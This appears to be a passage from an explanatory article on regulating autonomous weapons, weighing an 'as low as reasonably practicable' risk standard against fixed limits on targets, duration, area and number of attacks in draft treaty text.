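Mariarosaria Taddeo and colleagues suggest a standard from safety engineering instead, under which people reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". British safety law generally takes this to mean that they may stop only when reducing the risk further would take money, time or effort grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For example, a commander might be able to cut the chance of a wrong attack from 4% to 1% by sending an aircraft to look at the area first, and from 1% to 0.9% by watching it for another month. She would have to send the aircraft but probably not wait the month.

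The "as low as reasonably practicable" standard adapts to each mission, which a single threshold cannot do. But the person who wants to launch the weapon usually also decides what is practicable. Sri Lanka's delegate raised a similar problem in Geneva when she objected to adding "as feasible" to a paragraph on human judgement, arguing that the phrase would turn a legal duty into a "discretionary operational preference". The standard also needs a maximum acceptable risk. Otherwise, a weapon with a 40% chance of hitting civilians would meet the standard if nobody had a practicable way to reduce that chance, even though the risk is far too high for most missions.

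### Limits without a threshold

Negotiators could also restrict how armies use the weapons instead of measuring predictability. The December draft lists limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. It would also have states prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning. The ICRC wants binding limits of this kind, and would allow the weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.

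An investigator could check some of these limits without knowing what the commander foresaw. If the rules allowed half an hour and a weapon struck 65 minutes after launch, either someone broke the rules or the timer failed. The investigator would need a trustworthy record of the launch, so Utrecht's proposal for operational logs would be useful even in a treaty that didn't mention traceability.

A cap on the number of attacks limits the number of wrong targets attacked, even if nobody can predict what the weapon will do. A munition limited to two attacks can attack at most two wrong targets, however badly it recognises targets in a new place. The cap does not limit how many people each strike kills, though, and an army could launch more munitions.

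These limits still depend on functions working reliably, but the functions are simpler. Engineers can run a timer 3,000 times on a bench, and the results should predict its performance in a city fairly well, much better than bench tests of an image recogniser would. Geographic boundaries are harder to guarantee than time limits because they rely on navigation signals that an enemy can jam or imitate.

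The size of the limits is difficult to set because a single figure for all missions would be too strict in some places and too loose in others. Ten square kilometres of open sea may contain nobody, while the same area of a city may contain 100,000 people. The December draft gives no figures and says only that states "should" take these measures. Stop Killer Robots warned on 3 September that the revised draft could turn the measures into an "optional menu". If the expert group does not agree on firmer limits by its 2028 deadline, each army will continue to set its own.
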